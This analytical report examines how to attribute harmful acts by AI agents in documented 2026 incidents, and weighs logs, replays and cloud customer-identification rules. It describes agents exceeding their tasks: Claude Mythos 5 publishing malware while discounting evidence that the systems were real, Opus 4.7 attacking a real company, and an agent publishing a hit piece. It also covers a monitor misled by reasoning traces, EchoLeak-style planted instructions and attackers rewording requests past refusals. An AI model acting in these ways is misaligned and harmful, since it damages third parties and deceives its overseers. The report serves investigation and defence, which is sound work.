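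The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings. At about 11:30 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the site during a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Claude filled in the form for a real case, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and naming a street mentioned on the page. Anthropic's rules for the test barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but not from submitting forms.

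On 28 September, Anthropic found in its own test logs that Claude had submitted the tip, so it knew from the start which model was responsible and nobody had to work back from the tip. It told the police on 7 October. Officers met the company the next day and then found the matching entry in their tip records. The notification email was still in the spam folder.

Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip, although the police and the press have generally described the delay as two months. For the first 72 days, Anthropic did not know about the tip, because its review had started with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk tasks like this one last. The other nine days are harder to excuse. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review, but it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip. The police could have used those nine days to make sure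 that no detective was relying on the tip.

The police would probably never have identified the sender on their own. The message asked them to get in touch, but the name and contact fields were blank. A careful reader might have noticed this, and also that the street was already on the page. But people send useless tips too, so neither oddity points to an AI system, let alone a particular one. If the website had logged the sender's network address, the police might have been able to trace it to Anthropic or a cloud operator. They would then have needed Anthropic's records to establish whether the message came from a company test or from one of the many customers who use Haiku 4.5.

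The police also had no reason to investigate, because they did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Al Jazeera called it the first known case of an AI system sending a false tip to the authorities. It came to light only because one company searched its own logs, so there may well have been others.

### Gaps in the logs

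A developer can search only the records it has kept, and it may not know what is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, around 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with Claude on platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to Anthropic's reviewers.

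Anthropic published a risk report in February without considering these platforms, while the gap was still open. It still had the raw transcripts when it found the gap, so it could do the missing review late. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message a person had sent and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly worrying misuse, but a few conversations contained information that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

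Staff sorted the flags by who had sent the messages, which cut the number they had to read by more than 90 percent. This was risky because, as Anthropic acknowledged, a malicious person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer by one of its outside vendors. That person's transcripts would have been among the 378 that staff mostly set aside. If staff drew the 30 they read from those 378, and five belonged to an impostor, they had only about a one in three chance of reading any of the five.

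Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If it had already deleted the raw transcripts, it could not have checked those eleven months.

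## Deciding whether an AI system acted on its own or was directed

Even a complete transcript may not show whether anyone wanted the agent to do what it did. Before Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, Anthropic had told it to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Nobody had told it to publish malware or specified which systems were off limits. Calling the action autonomous is accurate, but it leaves out most of what a victim or a court would want to know.

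An investigator learns more by asking who set the goal, who chose the harmful step, who approved it, who knew about it, and who could have stopped it. In the PyPI case, Anthropic set the goal and Claude chose the harmful step. No person approved it, and apparently none knew about it until Anthropic searched its records in July. Anthropic acknowledged that it or Irregular, which built the test, might have prevented the step by checking the network connection beforehand or watching the logs during the run.

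Most cases resemble one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Who set the goal | Who chose the harmful step | Who approved it | Who knew | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step direction | User | User | User, each time | User | User, at any step |
| Broad order, with the AI filling in the steps | User | Mostly the AI | User, in outline | User knew the purpose, perhaps not each act | User, or the provider's safeguards |
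| Harmless task pursued by harmful means | User | AI | Nobody | Perhaps nobody until later | User, if watching |
| Instructions planted by a third party | User set the original task, the third party the harmful one | Third party, or the AI on its orders | Nobody on the user's side | Third party | Provider, by filtering what the agent reads |

An AI system's actions are directed whether a person dictates each step or gives only a broad order, and many cases fall between the two. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Check Point Research (2026) reports that the recovered records contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI carried out. That is about five commands per prompt, so the attacker was closely involved but did not dictate every command. Anthropic's *Disrupting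 the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a case in which a person set the tasks and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Mythos 5, by comparison, took more than 1,800 actions in the PyPI run without any further message from a person. Such figures measure how closely a person supervised the system, not what that person intended. Someone who orders an agent to rob a company has directed the robbery even if they send it no further messages.

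Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which a harmless task went wrong. The researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer and walked away, and the agent went on to change the computer's system until it was unusable. The Hugging Face intrusion also went beyond the assigned task, although that task was itself a hacking test.

Their example of planted instructions is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Researchers found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data, without the user doing anything. In a real attack of this kind, the sender of the email would have directed the theft, not the owner of the account.

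### Causes and the records that test them

To find out why an agent took a harmful step, Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other high-risk industries. They sort causes into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices of training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every use), and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled these conditions, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, choosing badly, or carrying out a good choice badly. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

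The PyPI incident had causes of all three kinds. Two contextual factors were the open internet connection and a prompt stating that there was no connection. Claude's misreading of the evidence around it was a cognitive error. Anthropic found the likely system factor only by examining its own training records. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on exercises that taught the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version trained without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls this choice a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 behave worse than later models, though it has not found a single root cause.

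The framework is less useful when a person directed the harm. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task, so an agent that hacks a company at its user's request has not made one. An investigator could still use the framework to work out why the safeguards did not stop the agent.

Investigators need different records to test for different causes. They need the system prompt, the developer's change logs, and logs from the code around the model to test for system factors. User messages, tool details, and any outside text the agent read are evidence of contextual factors. Cognitive errors are visible mainly in the reasoning trace and the model's outputs and actions, which can also help investigators test for the other two groups of causes.

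The same records can show who directed an agent. The system prompt, for example, may contain an instruction that appears in no user's message. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who saw those conversations but not the system prompt would have thought Grok had raised the subject by itself.

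Users can also write standing instructions. In an extortion campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025, the attacker listed preferred techniques in a file that Claude Code consults when it responds to prompts. Anthropic considered the file only a guide, because Claude still decided which data to steal and how to word the extortion demands. An investigator needs both the file and the transcript to tell which decisions the attacker made and which Claude made.

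User messages show what a person asked for, and their timing shows whether the request came before the harmful step. A message sent afterwards cannot have directed that step, but it may show that the person knew about it and let the agent continue. Even a genuine recorded approval does not prove that the person knew what the agent went on to do. *Lab Notes* (2026), a post on a digital forensics blog, observes that Claude Code users often grant broad permission at the start of a session and may not review every action.

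Tool calls are the best record of what the agent did. According to *Lab Notes*, Claude Code stores each exact command with its time and full output by default. The outputs matter because planted instructions often arrive in them. To diagnose EchoLeak fully, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it and the steps Copilot took between reading it and answering. They could then tell whether Copilot treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories do not include this information.

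### Anthropic's revised explanation

Anthropic relied too heavily on the reasoning trace in its first account of the summer's incidents, although the trace seems to be the most direct evidence of whether a model acted on its own or was directed. On 30 July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault was in the test setup. It wrote that the setup had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

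By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as its own security. In September it cited biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

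The company changed its account after testing the trace against other evidence. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the PyPI run one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so about 1 percent of the time during the run. It could evidently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

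Staff also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of its answers soon after it committed to the PyPI plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm more often when staff described the answer as a private note (27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise), though Anthropic does not consider this a large effect.

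None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading, and its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak hints of unstated doubt. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own incident. *For the General Counsel*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that the institute could not yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An investigator may therefore have to leave open what the model knew, even when the knowledge of the people involved is clear.

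Claude pursued the goal Anthropic gave it, but it chose to publish malware and use a security company's stolen credentials, neither of which Anthropic's instructions mentioned. The Next Web described the model as behaving exactly as instructed, on a false premise that it defended against the evidence, which is a fair description of the goal but not of these two choices.

A misleading reasoning trace can also influence whoever reads it. The monitor that would have missed the PyPI intrusion flagged only about 1 percent of Claude's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50 percent when staff removed the reasoning and left the tool calls, results and user messages. An investigator would do better to read the tool calls and form a view before reading the trace. Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative, because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing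 out how.

### Replaying the run

A developer can also test an explanation by loading a transcript up to a chosen point, having the same model continue from there many times, and counting how often the model repeats the harmful act. It can then do the same with an edited transcript to see whether the count changes.

Anthropic replayed the transcript of an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. With the transcript unedited, Opus 4.7 acted against the real system in about 69 percent of replays. When staff added a registration record showing that the business was real and years old, the rate barely changed, at 67 percent. It fell to 23 percent with a notice that access was not permitted, and almost all of those cases were limited to reading data. It fell to zero with an explicit prohibition in a user message. Opus 4.7 apparently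 attacked because it assumed it had permission, and a clear order not to would probably have stopped it.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Staff replayed the moment just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added evidence. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when staff added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

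Replays can also show that a transcript recorded an unusual outcome. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When staff replayed that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

Anthropic also built new simulated tests that recreated parts of the incidents and ran them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The figure was 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. The tasks were similar, so differences this large must come mostly from the models, which supports the view that the models chose the harmful steps themselves.

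The 82 percent figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do such things in ordinary use. An automated auditor ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. In every harmful run in these tests, the model also correctly believed that the situation was fake in some way.

A replay shows what a model tends to do without an order, but it cannot establish that nobody gave one in the original run. It can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 undirected runs. An investigator who replayed the run 100 times would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing the harmful act, and might conclude that somebody ordered it. But if people run 100,000 such agents once each, about 100 will do it unprompted.

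Usually only the developer can carry out this test. Ezell and colleagues note that a reconstruction may require the same model version, settings and surrounding code, and they recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators in serious cases. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broad access for its investigation and has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use the transcript to check Anthropic's reading of the run, but they cannot replay the run without the model.

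### Two cases seen from outside

Outsiders can sometimes answer most of these questions without the developer if they get the agent's logs. In June 2026, OALABS, a group of malware researchers, published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had put Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions, with prompts, tool use and reasoning, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. Such finds may become common, since Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reports that these agents leave prompt logs on the machines where people run them.

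Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes logs that show a person giving the models broad orders. Given prompts as vague as "recon this", Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The attacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. The models raised only ten policy objections in total, and the attacker got around most of them by rewording the request.

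Although the attacker typed little, their later requests make it fairly clear that they understood what Claude was doing. They asked Claude what the stolen data might be worth, and it ranked the companies by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine". The skill of the attacks is weak evidence about the attacker, because most of it came from Claude. Anthropic (2026) warned investigators in September that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who was behind an operation.

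Even these logs could have led to the wrong person. The copy of Claude belonged to a software developer whose server the attacker broke into on 2 February, so the directory held records of both the developer's website projects and the attacker's break-ins. OALABS separated the two by putting the sessions in chronological order. The attacker had also asked Claude to edit a CV containing their full name and location, and the researchers believe the attacker was a young man in Addis Ababa. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* adds that the activity matched business hours there.

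Nobody outside has comparable logs for the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, in February 2026. Willison (2026) reported at the time that it ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shambaugh collected the agent's public GitHub activity with a reader's help. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

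No person works like that, so software was almost certainly producing the activity. But the timing does not show who chose the attack. As Shambaugh pointed out, somebody could have started the session with instructions to hit back at anyone who got in the agent's way.

Someone claiming to be the AI agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack on the developer or reading it first, and said they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

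If this is true, the operator set a harmless goal and the agent chose harmful means. The operator could still have stopped the agent, and by their own account had chosen not to supervise it. They also kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The operator published the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md, which included instructions not to stand down and not to let "humans or AI" bully it. These are weaker than an order to attack someone, but they make the attack less surprising. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared. An edit history could show whether the operator or the agent wrote it.

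The operator's statement is difficult to check. It appeared on the agent's blog, which suggests that the writer controlled the agent, but the writer could have invented the rest. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The denials before and after it suggest that the writer accidentally left out "not", but no log is available to confirm this.

The Shamblog estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. On the ODNI scale, 75 percent is "likely". Confidence in the basis for that judgment should be low, because much of the evidence comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their role.

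The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. But the provider whose model wrote the attack would probably still have received SOUL.md with the request, along with any order the operator had just given. If that provider had stored the request, it might have been able to find it by searching for the text of the post, and so determine whether the agent had acted on its own or been directed.

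## Identifying customers through cloud operators

If an attacker's agent runs on an open-weight model, there may be no developer that stored its requests. The agent still needs computers, and if someone rented them from a cloud operator, the operator has records of the rental. Those records may identify the customer, but they contain far less about what the agent did than a developer's transcripts would.

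### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues based their survey of operators' records on privacy policies, public data and conversations with the companies.

| Information | Examples | Does the operator have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Names, identity documents, tax numbers, card details, login addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Rental | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
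| Activity across machines | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| Activity within a machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some operators do | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| Content | Code, data, the model and its instructions | Normally not | No need to |

The operator also runs the network, so it can usually log which outside addresses a machine exchanged data with and how much, although encryption normally hides the content.

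An operator may know that a customer rented eight chips in March and kept them busy at night, but not which model ran on them or what anyone told it to do. Some operators sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what customers are running. Heim and colleagues hope that this technology will eventually let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. This might help a company show that it follows the rules, but an attacker would have no reason to provide such proof.

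Operators can sometimes guess what kind of work a customer is doing from its chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with little traffic to or from the internet. An agent breaking into a company would probably produce an uneven load and plenty of outside traffic, but so would a customer service chatbot. The attacker could also rent the chips from one operator and use a cheap machine at another to run the program that carries out the model's commands. The victim's logs would then lead to the second operator, which might not know that an AI model was involved.

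So these records are most useful when a victim can supply a network address and a time, because the operator can then look up which customer had that address and what else the customer rented. Even a correct match may identify a bystander, as it would have with Modal's customer in the Hugging Face case.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

The idea of identifying customers for AI computing began with export controls rather than incident attribution. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted to close that gap and give the US government early warning when somebody was building an unusually powerful model.

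Their scheme starts with a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer's rented chips perform. They suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the strongest models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would reach the threshold. Operators already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into calculations. Operators would get a warning when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

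A customer above the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation and a list of directors. It would also have to identify its beneficial owners (anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it) and give their home addresses and identity numbers. The operator would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models.

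The operator would keep records of each decision to provide or refuse computing above the threshold, partly to help later investigations. It would report to the government any customer that matched an official "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs included being on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing than the leading models needed. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order an operator to stop serving a customer.

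Egan and Heim wanted the unit to impose serious fines because US banks had largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also became more evasive, splitting their money into smaller amounts because banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try splitting up their computing in the same way.

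One footnote suggests that identity checks could stop an AI agent from acquiring computers for itself, since the agent would have to show that it was a legitimate legal entity. The footnote is more relevant to incidents like those of 2026 than most of the scheme is, but these checks would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, which took over a sandbox that someone else was paying for.

### Operators as intermediaries

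Heim and colleagues turned customer identification into a broader account of what operators could do on a government's behalf. They described four roles:

- **Securing.** Operators help protect AI models from theft. This matters for attribution because a thief who runs a stolen model privately leaves its developer with no usage records.
- **Keeping records.** Operators store information about who used which computers, so that investigators can trace the cause of an incident and the people responsible.
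- **Verifying.** Operators check who their customers are and whether the work on the machines fits what the customers have declared.
- **Enforcing.** Operators limit or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules.

Record keeping is the least intrusive of these roles, because operators already do much of it and need not analyse what they store. Heim and colleagues compare it with the record keeping that banks and telephone companies do for the police. An operator could give regulators general figures on request and withhold the details until an investigation required them. The proposal also covers companies that use their own data centres, so an AI developer would not be exempt because it called its use internal.

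Verification is less dependable. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate in classifying customers' workloads may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer. Enforcement is also limited, because an operator can close an account at once but cannot block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a victim proved that an attack came from one customer's copy of an open-weight model, the operator could close that customer's account but would have no direct way to find other customers using the same model for the same purpose.

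### What became of the idea

The US government proposed its own version on 29 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposed rule implemented a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It would have required US cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, as Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary ban or restrict service to particular customers or countries.

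Mondaq (2024) adds that the proposed rule would have given companies a year to set up their checks and required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers generally, whether or not they trained large models, so they would have covered an attacker abroad who rented one server. For attribution, the rule was better designed than Egan and Heim's proposal, although it left out American customers.

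The Commerce Department does not appear to have adopted the rule by December 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order from Trump's first term, so the department could have gone ahead with them.

Congress and the Commerce Department have since concentrated on the original problem of Chinese companies renting restricted chips. Cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote access to restricted technology. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security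 Act* reports that BIS could do so where use of an item might pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself require identity checks. BIS would decide later which chips, countries and customers to cover, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let operators voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, argued that companies needed "legal clarity" to make such reports, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). If so, operators in June 2026 were not required to report their suspicions about customers and were unsure whether they could.

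In November 2026, BIS restricted remote access to chips without waiting for either bill. The sponsors of the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act had argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). BIS instead attached the restriction to the export of the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

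"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

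The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned (quoted in CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

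The rule may, as a side effect, give investigators better ownership records for some large customers. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to prevent companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Because the rule works through export licences, it does not obviously apply to chips that stay in the United States. It also does not help identify small customers or customers from countries not on its list.

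| Measure | Who would identify or report customers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Operators, for customers above a training threshold | A proposal without a US law behind it |
| Cloud infrastructure rule, January 2024 | US operators and their resellers, for foreign customers | Apparently still only a proposal |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later BIS rules | Passed the House on 12 January 2026; awaiting a Senate vote in late July, with no sign of passage since |
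| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Operators, voluntarily | Apparently still a bill |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Exporters and data centres, for large users tied to listed countries | In force since 19 November; public comments open until 19 January 2027 |

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

### Why agents fall below the thresholds

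Training a leading model takes far more computing than using one. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a customer rents eight chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them at 40 percent of their capacity for a 30-day month of about 2.6 million seconds:

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

That is roughly 10²², about one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The customer would need around a thousand years to reach it. Eight chips are also far below the roughly 750 in the November 2026 rule.

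However, they are enough to run a capable agent. An open-weight model that uses 40 billion of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, or word fragment, needs about 80 billion operations per token. Hugging Face's staff recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion. If an agent had to process 50,000 tokens for each action, the whole intrusion would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or six hours on the eight chips. Real systems are often less efficient, but even at a tenth of that speed the work would take less than three days.

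Egan and Heim explicitly left running models for later, and their approach is much harder to apply at this scale. They expected most customers to be either far above the threshold or nowhere near it, leaving operators with few borderline cases. They also noted that an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves a sales team, which gives the operator a chance to ask questions. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, eight chips for a month would cost about $17,000, and a customer might well order them through a website without speaking to anyone.

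Lowering the threshold to 10²² would bring in many start-ups and university laboratories but still miss the eight-chip customer, who would finish the month just below it. To include the six-hour intrusion, the government would have to set the threshold below 10²⁰. Anyone who rented eight chips for a working day would come close to that level, so the amount of computing would barely help identify which customers deserve attention.

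### The costs of checking everyone

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. Heim and colleagues respond to concerns about surveillance partly by noting that operators would not read customers' code or data, which would still be true if the checks covered everyone. They also argue that the largest customers are a small number of companies, and that European data protection law mainly protects individuals. This second argument fails at a threshold of eight chips, because many of the customers would be individuals. Operators would have to collect identity documents from students and hobbyists, and anyone who broke into an operator's systems could steal those documents.

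The expense would also grow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. Banks have many more customers than cloud operators, so this is not a forecast. But Egan and Heim's claim that their scheme would be cheap depended on it covering very few customers.

Companies may also worry about giving secrets to competitors, because many of the largest cloud operators build AI models or have close ties to companies that do. Egan and Heim reply that an operator already knows how many chips a customer uses and how they are connected, because the customer specifies this in the order. But a rival could learn something new from a statement of what the computing is for or where the money came from. Operators might also need to compare customer lists to catch someone who splits an order between them, and sharing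 those lists could breach competition law. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

The objection that business would move abroad is harder to answer for small customers. Egan and Heim accepted that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might go to countries with looser rules. They wanted it to persuade its allies to adopt similar checks and, if necessary, to threaten to withhold chips from those who refused. This could work for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which few companies can supply. It is much less likely to work for a single server, because an attacker needs only one operator anywhere in the world that does not check who its customers are.

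Egan and Heim briefly suggested a compromise that suits attribution better than a lower threshold. Operators would make light checks on every customer and fully investigate the owners, funding and purpose of only the largest. The light checks could include confirming the customer's identity and payment method and logging which account had which machine and network address at what time. An operator could keep these records private until an investigator presented a victim's log and a legal order, and would not need to classify anyone's work or send routine reports to the government. The checks would have to cover American customers too, because otherwise a foreign attacker could avoid them by claiming to be American.

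## When an account does not lead to its real user

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. Software usually accesses a model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, and the provider accepts the key from anyone who sends it. Even complete and accurate usage records can therefore lead investigators to the wrong person.

| How the link breaks | What the provider's record shows | Whom it wrongly points to | What could repair the link |
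|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a key or account | A genuine customer's name and payments | The victim of the theft | The victim's own logs, to separate its requests from the thief's |
| A reseller pools its customers | One busy account, or thousands of small ones | The reseller, or one imaginary person who did everything | The reseller's logs of which customer sent what |
| A company fronts for another | A registered company | The front company and its country | Ownership records, contracts and payments |
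| An AI agent uses a credential it found | The credential's owner | The owner | The agent's transcript, from the developer of its model |

### Stolen and found keys

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys and broke into at least 14 of its 42 targets. The attacker's software rotated between keys, which mixed the attack with the owners' ordinary work. Tracing the attack to Claude and then to the accounts used would have identified the owners of the stolen keys.

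The owner of a stolen key can help by identifying which requests came from its own machines, since the rest are presumably the thief's. The content of the requests may help too. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which one of them continued building a shop for stolen payment cards. Few legitimate customers would have such a project, and finding it under two accounts would be good evidence that the same person used both. A provider could not make this comparison under a zero data retention contract.

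Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test system that made it reveal the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The criminal's setup then automatically switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and others. An investigator watching the criminal's original account would have seen the activity stop partway through. The rest of the activity ran through the vendor's account, so the vendor appeared to be attacking itself.

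An AI agent can also pick up a credential without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The service that accepts the credential records a login by the credential's owner. If the credential was already public, many other people could have used it. The agent's transcript should show who did, because it records the agent reading the credential and then using it. But if an agent found an API key for a model and switched its own work to that key, the later part of the transcript would be in the key owner's account, perhaps at a different company.

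### Resellers and front companies

Anthropic found that one Claude account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used the account to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for work at a state-associated laboratory with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anyone reading only that conversation would have taken the account holder for a virologist.

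There is a large market in this kind of access, partly because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The resellers get some of their access from criminals who collect keys that businesses accidentally left in apps or public code. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for secrets. Other access comes from accounts opened under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

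Buyers in this market may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap Claude access but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. As a result, strangers' Claude requests could appear on the account of a customer who had never received an answer from Claude through the service.

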